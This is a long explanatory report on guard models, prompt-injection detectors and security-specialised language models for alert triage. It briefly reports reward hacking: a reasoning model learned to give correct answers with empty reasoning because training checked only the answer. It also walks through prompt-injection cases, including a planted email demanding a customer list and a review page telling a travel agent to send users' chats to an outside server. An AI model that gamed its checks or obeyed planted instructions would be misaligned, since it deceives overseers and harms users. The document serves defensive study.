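# Using security-specialised language models to detect prompt injection and triage intrusion alerts

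## What "model against model" means

Organisations now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to defend computer systems against attack. Some of these models inspect the text that another AI system reads or writes. Others search the records of ordinary computer networks for signs of an intruder. Many are security-specialised models, which a developer has trained further on cybersecurity text or tasks. The usual reason for the extra training, given by the market-research firm LeadLeo (2024), is that general models are of limited use in security work until they have learned the field's specialist knowledge.

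Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from outside the company, contains a sentence telling the assistant to send a customer list to an address the sender controls. Before the assistant receives the message, a guard model reads it. Guard models inspect what other models read, write or do. This one labels the message "suspicious", the mail software holds it back, and the verdict goes to the company's security team as an alert. A second model reads the alert alongside other records, such as who else received mail from the same sender, and recommends that a person investigate. It may also draft advice on remediation, the steps that contain an attack or fix the weakness it exploited.

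This chain can fail in several ways. The guard can miss the sentence, or hold back a harmless message that somebody needed. The second model can dismiss a real attack as noise. If the alert quotes the email, the second model also reads the attacker's words.

### Prompt injection

The sentence in the email is a prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Miller, in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, names a changed goal and leaked data as the possible results. (The model in that title, PIGuard, is a guard model from Washington University in St. Louis. It came first among the models that Mozilla AI compared in a large experiment.)

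In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's own input, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, email or log. The user may never notice it because, as 科技行者's *当AI助手被人下药，它该怎么"清醒"过来* (2026) explains, the hidden sentence is meant for the AI and not the person who asked for help. People who aren't professional hackers can try this too. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) presents real résumés with content intended to make a hiring model overrate the candidate. When an attacker plants such text in a log or alert field, it is called a log-borne prompt injection, which matters a good deal for the second model in the email case.

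A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although people often use the two terms loosely. In a jailbreak, the user prompts a model to produce something its developer forbids. The user is therefore the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between jailbreaking, which yields harmful content, and hijacking, which makes the system carry out the attacker's task. A jailbreak typically asks for something that looks harmful, but an injected instruction may ask the assistant to forward a file, which would be fine if the user had asked for it. A filter trained to spot harmful requests may therefore miss the injection.

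Industry documents do not always distinguish unauthorised use of a model's tools from the production of forbidden content. *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper that the telecoms company China Unicom wrote with 360, Huawei and others, puts both under the heading "prompt attacks". A buyer who reads that a product stops prompt attacks still has to ask which kind the vendor tested.

The obvious remedy is to tell the assistant to ignore any request that it finds in outside material. cyt0809 (2026), in *Day 10｜45 次提示注入*, a developer's post on the Taiwanese site iThome, starts from exactly such a line in the author's own assistant and works out why it does not settle the matter. A simple application builds its prompt by joining strings. Write *I* for the operator's instructions, *s* for a text separator and *D* for the outside data; the model receives

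*P* = *I* + *s* + *D*.

Because *D* can also contain the separator, two different pairs of instructions and data can produce the same *P*. The post gives an example in which two pairs produce the same 79-character string, but the operator's part ends at a different place in each. No procedure can therefore recover the boundary from *P* alone. The program that joins the instructions and data has the boundary's position, but the model never receives it.

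That argument applies when the texts are simply joined. Developers can preserve the boundary by reserving a marker that outside text can never contain. But the model is only trained to follow the marker, which makes the right response likely without guaranteeing it, and the same network still processes the text on both sides. The model also can't ignore every request in the data, because a worker who wants an email summarised needs to know if it asks to move a meeting. So the difficulty is partly engineering and partly deciding what the assistant should do with a request from a stranger.

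A guard model adds a check around the assistant but does not fix that difficulty within it. According to the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), guard models moderate another model's input and output without retraining it or changing how it generates answers. This makes them attractive to a company that rents its assistant and cannot retrain it.

### Alerts and error rates

The guard's verdict goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The SOC works from a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and raises alerts. An alert is a notice that recorded activity matched a rule or looked unusual, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff. Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate or escalate.

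Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose a guard reads 1,000 emails, 10 of which carry hidden instructions, and flags 9 of those 10 along with 30 harmless emails. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is about 3% (30 of 990), but its precision is only 23% (9 of 39), so roughly three in four alerts an analyst opens are false. These counts do not determine the attack success rate, because the missed email does damage only if the assistant follows its instructions.

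A single figure from a vendor is worth little, because a guard can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, a comparison by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group of the built-in filters on three cloud platforms, counts both the safe content that the filters block and the harmful content that gets through. The source of the attacks also matters, because a guard can do well on a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, but badly against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence.

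### The slogan and the product

In China, the idea of using models to watch models has a slogan, 以模制模 ("using models to restrain models"). *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (古, 2025) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, used the phrase at an AI forum in Tianjin on 29 May 2025. Zhou first used it narrowly, to mean that a security model should solve the security problems of large models. These problems included prompt injection, hallucination (a model's tendency to produce false statements), and the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) might send important emails by mistake or halt a production line. Zhou then widened the phrase to cover the use of AI to modernise digital defence in general.

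The idea of using AI to counter AI threats is older than the phrase 以模制模. In June 2024, 奇安信's *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), a conference issue of the magazine of 360's rival QiAnXin, reported experts' view that AI should solve the security problems it brings. Jiang Nan, an information-technology manager at the oil company Sinopec, called this beating magic with magic. Two months later, Zhou argued in a China Daily interview that AI must counter AI-enhanced threats (Ma, *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, 2024). 360 describes itself as the first to propose 以模制模. No earlier use of the exact phrase has come to light, so the company may well be right about the words, but its claim to the idea is much weaker.

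By September 2025 the slogan had a product. 古 (2025), in *360胡振泉:共建跨境AI安全生态,联合云南电信筑牢数字丝路防线*, reported a speech in which Hu Zhenquan, president of 360's digital security group, presented the company's Large Model Security Guard (大模型安全卫士) as a combination of four agents:

- The content agent monitors what a model generates for false information, sensitive statements and breaches of the rules.
- The agent-security agent is supposed to prevent attackers from hijacking an AI agent, and to stop the agent from exceeding its permissions.
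- The software agent scans AI software for vulnerabilities and audits its code.
- The risk-assessment agent uses data and past cases to predict threats to an AI system.

Only the agent-security component directly addresses the hidden instruction in the email. The content agent handles compliance with rules on what a model may publish. Hu called this compliance the lifeline of cross-border business.

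By November 2025, when the company released a white paper that pairs protection added to a model from outside with protection built into the platform, the slogan had become 以模治模 (古, 2025, *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网*). The new character sounds the same as the old one but means "govern" instead of "restrain". In a March 2026 interview, Zhou also spoke of 以AI对抗AI, or pitting AI against AI (马, *《环球时报》采访全国政协委员、360集团创始人周鸿祎:智能体或改变网络安全格局*). In September 2026, *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明* (雷, 2026) described the guard product as an "examiner" that looks for risks before a model's launch and a "doorman" that blocks attacks once the model is running.

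There is little published evidence that any of this works. Press accounts of the product's presentation and of the company's 2026 evaluation report contain no scores. In June 2026, 紫牛新闻's *大模型出现幻觉怎么办* (2026) reported one figure, 360's claim that its engine for recognising malicious intent raised the "safety level" of DeepSeek R1 and other mainstream models from 82% to 94%. If that level means the share of attacks a model withstands, failures fell from 18 in 100 to 6, which would be a substantial gain. But the article does not define the measure, describe the attacks or give a false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot check the number or compare it with anyone else's.

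### Two jobs under one name

*大模型安全研究报告（2024 年）*, a 2024 report by Alibaba Cloud and a Chinese state research academy (阿里云与中国信息通信研究院), treats the security of large models themselves (大模型自身安全) and the use of large models for security (大模型赋能安全) as two subjects. The slogan "model against model", which appeared well after the report, does not distinguish between them.

A model that guards another model has to read prompts, documents, answers and tool calls, often while a user waits, and stop the protected model from acting on text it should not follow. A model that looks for attacks on ordinary systems reads logs and alerts about laptops, servers and accounts, and the attacker may use no AI at all. Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. A guard that reliably finds a planted instruction in an email may still be unable to tell an attacker using a stolen password from an employee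 logging in on holiday.

360 has increasingly used the phrase for both. In June 2026 it announced Yitianzhen (仪天阵). IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026) describes it as a system that plans its own tasks, judges alerts and coordinates the response. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described it as a tool for streamlining cyber defence and incident response. By September Zhou was presenting the search for software flaws, automated defence and the control of AI agents as one programme of 以模治模, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛 提出“以模治模”AI安全治理新路径* (2026). That article is labelled as company publicity.

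Some of the company's work doesn't fit neatly into either job. An undated report by 360 describes how its security model helped researchers find nearly 40 vulnerabilities in software for running language models and building applications on them, including the widely used llama.cpp and Dify. This is ordinary code auditing, although the software is used for AI.

### The argument for it, and the basic worry

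Supporters first cite speed and numbers. IT168 reports Zhou's argument that attackers can copy hacking agents and run them all at once, while defenders still rely on a few experts who analyse incidents by hand, and that the only solution is to counter computing power with computing power. In *The future is AI vs. AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) report similar views among American executives and researchers, and point to the AI company Hugging Face, which used a language model to assess a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

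Their article also makes a better argument, about meaning. People who write rules for an AI system have to imagine in advance every way it might misbehave. One executive compared this to a parent who forbids a teenager to leave by the doors or windows but doesn't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. A list of banned phrases similarly catches only the wordings its author thought of, whereas a language model can often recognise the same request in a paraphrase or another language. The argument is limited but seems right, and it explains why keyword filters alone are a poor defence against hidden instructions. However, many of those who make the broader case sell the defences they recommend, and Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams already struggle to choose among the available products.

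A guard model may share the weaknesses of the model it protects. It has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so it faces the same problem of telling instructions from data. It may also be closely related to the assistant. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 13 guard models, all built on general-purpose models and six of them on models from Meta's Llama family. The four guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) are also built on general-purpose models, and they judge from text alone, without access to the protected model's internal activity.

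Suppose the guard misses one attack in ten and the assistant, left alone, would follow one in ten. If those failures are independent, one attack in a hundred succeeds. If the same attacks defeat both models, one in ten succeeds and the guard adds nothing. Common ancestry is a reason to expect some overlap, but how much is uncertain because further training changes a model's behaviour. The guard also has less power to abuse than the assistant. It can only return a verdict, so an attacker who takes it over cannot make it send the customer list, but can still make it return "safe" and let an attack through to the assistant.

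According to 紫牛新闻, 360's own chief scientist, Pan Jianfeng, has argued that uncertainty is inherent in large models, that no patch can remove it, and that one agent's mistake can grow as it passes to the next. Pan was explaining why AI agents need controls, but the argument applies equally to a guard whose verdict becomes the input of a triage model. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) concludes that guard models, including its own, produce both false positives and false negatives, especially where the meaning of a text depends on context, and that in high-stakes uses they should be one part of a larger safety process that keeps human oversight.

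## Choosing the model that does the guarding

An organisation that wants a model to guard against prompt injection or read its alerts has four broad choices. The smallest is a classifier with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which returns only a label or a score. A security-specialised model of roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters can also explain its verdict and still run on the organisation's own machines. A general frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, usually runs in its developer's data centre, and the customer pays for each request. The fourth choice is a frontier model, or a more permissive version of one, that some developers reserve for security teams they have vetted.

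### How a general model becomes a security model

Developers specialise a model for security in up to three steps, which *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) distinguishes by what each one teaches. Continued pretraining teaches the model what security texts look like, instruction tuning teaches it which questions to answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for a narrow result that a program can check. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has versions that illustrate all three steps.

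A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Continued pretraining resumes that exercise on security text. For a document with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, training adjusts the parameters to lower

*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

so the model gives a higher probability to each token that really came next.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco did this with Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Ready-made web collections were a poor fit because the usual filters keep text that reads like ordinary English and throw out vulnerability records full of code and abbreviations. The team therefore built its own crawler, which gathered more than 4 TiB of raw data. Filtering with a list of about 800 security terms let in too many irrelevant pages, so the team trained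 a small classifier on 26,000 documents labelled by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Small classifiers suit this sort of job because they can learn one distinction from a larger model's labels and apply it to a great deal of text with little compute. Just under 25 GiB of text remained at the end, about 0.6% of the raw data, or 5.1 billion tokens. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 billion for the same model, so the exact amount is uncertain. Either figure is small compared with the tens or hundreds of billions of tokens common in other fields.

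The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) describes a version that follows them reliably, which Cisco released in August 2025. The team first trained it on example requests with good answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They left new security knowledge to pretraining, citing earlier evidence that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it invent more false ones.

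The January 2026 version writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues started again from the base model and trained it on about two million synthetic examples, a little over a quarter of which concerned security. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model produced five answers to each problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the five answers and makes the right ones more likely, so a problem provides no training signal when all five are wrong.

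During this training, the model learned to give correct final answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the program checked only the answer. The developers added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty restores what looks like an explanation, but it doesn't check that the explanation led to the answer. This matters to security analysts who rely on the written reasoning to audit a verdict.

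### What the extra training bought

Kassianik and colleagues found that continued pretraining raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.0% to 72.0% on a test of matching vulnerability reports to the type of weakness behind them. The model scored about the same as Llama 3.1-70B (70.9%) and higher than GPT-4o-mini (65.9%). Its accuracy on threat-intelligence questions rose less, from 62.3% to 66.2%. Its scores on two broader tests of security knowledge did not change or fell by about a point, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.4 points.

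The reasoning version repeats this pattern against stronger competition. The scores below, in per cent, come from Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness type | 75.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| Same task, more recent records | 70.4 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
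| Threat-intelligence questions | 69.1 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| Multi-step threat reasoning | 41.1 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 72.5 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 |

Cisco's model, which fits on one workstation card, matches GPT-5 on weakness types, but GPT-5 is far ahead elsewhere. The weakness records are recent, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the match. Against Qwen-3-8B, a general model of the same size, Cisco's model wins only five of the report's ten security tests and loses the other five. Cisco trained it from a 2024 base model, and a newer base model without any security training had already overtaken it on general security knowledge.

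GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini all score between 72% and 73% on identifying weakness types, although they differ a good deal on other tasks. Some of the remaining errors may come from convention, such as how the database's maintainers choose between two plausible categories. A model can't work out such conventions by reasoning, but even a small one can learn them from examples. If that is right, the small model's advantage on this task should last through several generations of general models.

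These scores are also unreliable. DeepHat, another security-specialised model, got 66.4% on the weakness-type test in the 2025 report and 43.4% in the 2026 one, because the later test required the answer on the last line and DeepHat often put it elsewhere. More seriously, Weerawardhena and colleagues found that 75% to 92% of the questions in that test, depending on the method of comparison, appeared in one of the training datasets from Primus, a rival project. They also found that popular security benchmarks contain a great deal about application security but little about security operations, which is the work a SOC does.

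### CyberSOCEval

Meta and the security company CrowdStrike built a benchmark for that work. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on two tasks. For malware analysis, a model reads the log of what a malicious Windows program did when CrowdStrike ran it on an isolated machine, then answers multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. This task has 609 questions. For threat intelligence, the model reads a published report on an attacker or a piece of malware and answers questions that require it to connect facts across the report. This task has 588 questions, drawn from 45 reports.

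A question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and no others. If the correct options are A, C and D, a model that picks only A and C gets zero. The benchmark also records a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score, which divides the number of correct options the model picked by the number of options that were correct, picked or both. In this example, the Jaccard score is two thirds.

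Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. These figures are corrected for a bug that Microsoft researchers found in the original code, so they differ from those in the earliest press coverage. On the threat intelligence questions, models scored 43–53% when given the reports as images and 5 to 10 percentage points higher when given the text. Shortening the malware logs made little difference.

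Models that reason at length before answering had far outperformed others in mathematics and coding, but they had little advantage on this benchmark. Deason and colleagues suggested that developers had not trained them to reason about security data. This is the benchmark's best argument for specialisation, but the study did not test a security-specialised model.

There have been few later attempts to do so. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware task because the prompts run to 128,000 tokens, or about 32,000 after trimming, and the models were trained on sequences of at most 8,000. Input length can therefore rule out a small specialised model before its accuracy is tested.

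The newest malware scores come from a vendor, the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested the company's models on 478 of the questions. The unspecialised 4-billion-parameter base model scored 20.3% and the version with security training 20.7%, a difference of about two questions. The company's 30-billion-parameter model scored 28.2% and its 800-billion-parameter model 29.7%. On another test, investigating incidents through database queries, the base model scored 29.8%, its specialised version 31.0% and the largest model 72.6%.

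So the one direct comparison shows no benefit from specialisation on malware logs. But it tested only one training recipe, which did improve the small model at other security tasks, so a different recipe might still work. The scores also cover only one vendor's models and a base model, so they don't measure how much general models have improved since 2025, and the 34% ceiling may no longer hold.

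Security-specialised models are still much better at sorting inputs into established categories. For broad security knowledge, a newer general model is the better choice. For reading long, messy evidence, a model's size seems to matter more than its specialisation or how new it is, though support for this is thin.

### Frontier models with restricted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says these capabilities could make attacks more frequent and destructive without safeguards, but are also invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it extended access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The successor is Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities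 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Claude Fable 5 as the step that made the model broadly available while blocking cyber requests that could serve attack as well as defence. Both had reached version 5.1 by September. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal site, Anthropic calls them the same model with different safeguards. If so, a vetted customer gets a model that refuses less often but has no extra security training.

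OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than much more capable. It recommends that most defenders use the general GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified users.

GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August and did receive specialised training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it beat the general GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team that wanted clear advice for the people repairing the system would have been better off with the general model.

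OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as one for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes while staying within an authorised scope. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on an exploitation test, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison cannot show how much of the higher score came from security training and how much from a better base model, GPT-6 Astra.

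A restricted model isn't necessarily more capable than a public one. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that the publicly available GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level attack tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its partners.

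### Delay, cost, privacy and refusals

A classifier is faster than a model that writes its answer because it stops once it has read the text, while the writing model must then generate its answer token by token. Mayoral-Vilches measured both methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model, turning it into a classifier by attaching a small component that picks from fixed options. On a phishing test, the classifier took 61 milliseconds per request and reached 92.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malicious and harmless items). Writing out an answer took 635 milliseconds and reached 60.1%. Even the company's 800-billion-parameter model reached only 80.6% when it wrote its answers. On malware logs, however, the classifier scored 17.2%, against 20.7% for written answers. The faster method sacrifices little accuracy when the task is to recognise something, but rather more when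 the answer depends on piecing evidence together.

A guard model's delay adds up when it checks every tool call. If an assistant makes 20 calls to finish a job, a 60-millisecond check adds just over a second in total, and a two-second check adds 40 seconds. A 40-second wait is acceptable for an alert report, but many users would switch off a guard that slow.

Whether a model's price is acceptable depends on volume. Suppose an alert takes 2,000 tokens to read and 300 to answer. Mythos.one gives the price of Anthropic's 5.1 models as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so each alert would cost 3.5 cents. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists $20 and $100 for OpenAI's restricted model, which makes it 7 cents. At 10,000 alerts a day, the daily bill would be $350 or $700, which a large company may well accept. The same prices would be far too high for screening every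 email and web page an assistant reads.

Some general models are inexpensive. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) ranks models on finding and patching security bugs. In November the leader, Wonder, scored 80.4% at $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at 5 cents. A buyer who considers only the top-ranked model may therefore pay about 70 times as much for five percentage points. However, patching bugs is a different task from triaging alerts, and MiMo took 28 minutes per test.

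A local model costs little per item once the organisation owns the hardware, although somebody has to maintain it. Mayoral-Vilches estimates that the 4-billion-parameter model needs 9.6 GB of memory, the 30-billion one 36 GB and the largest 960 GB, which is too much for a workstation.

Privacy is the clearest reason to run a model locally. Security logs can contain passwords, network layouts and evidence of unfixed flaws, and some contracts forbid sending them to a third party. Mayoral-Vilches, who makes this argument, works for a company that sells local models, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Restricted frontier models don't solve the problem, because OpenAI requires vetted customers to accept closer monitoring as a condition of access.

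Refusals matter because security work is full of material that looks dangerous, and OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defence. When OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as exploit development, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with the looser safeguards for approved defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. However, few SOC analysts make such requests when they triage alerts, and OpenAI recommends the general model with looser safeguards for malware analysis and incident response.

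A local model isn't restricted by a provider's policy, but it may also have little safety training. Yang and colleagues gave Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning no dedicated safety training beyond a basic level, and they recommend adding guardrails when using it. Security training also doesn't make a model resistant to attack. In one of Mayoral-Vilches's prompt-injection tests, the general 4-billion-parameter base model made no unwanted tool requests in 165 trials, while its security-specialised version made 29.

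### Matching the model to the task

A small classifier is the natural choice for screening text before an assistant acts on it, because most alternatives are too slow or can't handle the volume. It needs training on injections, but general security knowledge seems to add nothing. When Mayoral-Vilches fitted the same kind of decision component to the 4-billion-parameter base model and to its security-specialised version, the two detected injected text equally well.

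A local security-specialised model suits sorting large volumes of data into stable categories, such as tagging vulnerabilities by type, and any work on logs that must stay on the organisation's own systems. Before adopting one, a team should test a recent open general model of the same size on its own data, because the comparison with Qwen-3-8B suggests that the specialised model could easily perform worse.

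General frontier models suit the smaller number of tasks that require reading long inputs or reasoning in several steps, such as analysing suspicious programs, resolving alerts that a first pass could not settle, and drafting remediation advice. Verified-defender access is worth seeking if refusals interfere with this work. The restricted cyber models are for authorised specialists who must prove that a flaw is exploitable, so a SOC that only triages alerts has little reason to apply for one.

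Many organisations will combine these, using a cheap model to screen everything and pass the doubtful cases to an expensive one. If the cheap model passes on 5% of the 10,000 alerts, the expensive model's daily bill falls from $350 to $17.50. But the expensive model cannot recover anything the cheap one discards, so if the first stage has 90% recall, the whole system's recall cannot exceed 90%.

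## Screening text for hidden instructions

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to plan a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. The agent opens a popular review site, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's earlier chats and send them to an outside server. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes how LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards for AI agents, processes such a page. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 and also uses it internally.

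When the agent fetches the page, a small classifier called Prompt Guard 2 scans the text. If the classifier flags the page, LlamaFirewall drops it and the agent plans the trip from other sources. If the classifier misses the hidden sentence, the agent reads it. The next defence is AlignmentCheck, a larger model that compares what the agent is doing with what the user requested. It should stop the run when the agent turns from hotels to the user's chats, before any request reaches the attacker's server.

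A screen can also check the user's own message, the results that tools return, and the agent's output, including any tool call it has proposed but not yet made. Screening text before the agent reads it can keep the attacker's words away from the agent, but the text must be classified without evidence of whether the agent would have followed them. A proposed action provides better evidence, but by then the agent has read the attacker's text, which may distort its answer to the user even if no tool call follows.

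### After a flag

Blocking is the simplest response, but it can leave much of the user's work unfinished. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. It combines 97 user tasks with planted attacks to make 629 cases. With no defence, an agent running on GPT-4o finished 69% of the users' tasks while under attack, and the attacks succeeded 16% of the time. With two screens that ended the run whenever they flagged something, attacks succeeded only 1–3% of the time, but the agent finished just 21% of the tasks. Without the screens, it would have ignored most of the attacks that stopped it. An attacker who can't steal anything from such a system can still stop it from working.

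Another response is to strip out the suspicious text and pass on the rest. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put one filter on what the agent sends to a tool and another, which they call a sanitiser, on what the tool sends back. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that this gave either no successful attacks or the lowest attack success rate on each of four public benchmarks. They also found bugs and flawed measures of success in those benchmarks, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

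A system can also warn the user or ask for approval. This makes sense before a payment or any other action that is hard to undo, but people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Settling the rules in advance is one way to interrupt less often. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes ClawGuard, a system in which the user confirms a set of rules for the session and the software then blocks any tool call that breaks them.

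Most of the results below come from static tests. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) names AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench as the main static tests for agents and notes that many defences lack a comprehensive evaluation.

### Rules and trained classifiers

The screen that needs the least computation is a list of text patterns. Munirathinam, an independent researcher who develops the open-source detector prompt-shield, tested its pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that were not used to write the rules. The rules caught 64% of the attacks in one benchmark, 55% in another and 85% in InjecAgent. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler planted instructions without such wording.

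A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following rules. Prompt Guard 2, one such classifier, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on small Microsoft models that read text but don't generate it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists ordinary web text and harmless requests among the training data. The data also included known injections and jailbreaks, attacks that Meta generated, and attacks its testers had used on the earlier version.

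The classifier gives each text a raw score for "benign" and another for "malicious". Ordinary training rewards it for raising the right one. Meta added a second term, inspired by a method for recognising unfamiliar inputs. That method computes a quantity called energy from the two raw scores, *f*ᵦ for benign and *f*ₘ for malicious:

*E*(*x*) = −log(exp *f*ᵦ(*x*) + exp *f*ₘ(*x*)).

A large negative energy means that at least one raw score is very high, as if the network had been trained on many similar texts. Meta penalises large negative energies on benign training examples. This discourages the classifier from fitting these examples too closely, which would make it unreliable on other kinds of harmless text.

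The change seems to have worked. On Meta's private English jailbreak test, with the alarm set to go off on 1% of harmless texts, recall rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the larger new model and 88.7% for the smaller one. Meta tested protection for agents separately, using AgentDojo and letting each classifier reduce the agent's useful work by 3%. The larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4%, and the best competitor, from ProtectAI, 22.2%.

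Results from outside Meta are much less even. A page of Mozilla AI's documentation, *Prompt Guard*, reports 97% recall on one collection of attacks, known as Gandalf. On another, from the company deepset, it reports an F1 score of only 0.24. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and is high only when both are. In a test on Singaporean government chatbots, which the next part describes, Prompt Guard's recall was 16%.

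Part of the explanation is that Meta built the classifier to label a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A planted sentence that asks for a file without mentioning earlier instructions may therefore fall outside the definition.

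The models' main advantages are speed and price. The larger model takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the smaller one takes 19. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a hosted price of $0.04 per million tokens, so screening a million web pages of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80. The smaller model is mainly for English text. Both models read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the operator has to split longer documents and scan each piece separately. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

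Classifiers tend to flag harmless text that uses the vocabulary of attacks, such as a question about how prompt injection works. Mozilla AI reports that Prompt Guard 2 has a false-positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, a test set of such texts, which is fairly good. Other filters do worse. Unit 42 found that the filters on the cloud platforms it compared often misclassified requests to review code. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a classifier built on the same family of Microsoft models as Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 62% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

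### A language model as judge

A larger model can read the text and reason about it before giving a verdict. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes the judge that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, runs as a shared service for public-service chatbots. The judge uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general model from Google, without further training. GovTech adapts it to the task only through the instructions and the required form of the answer.

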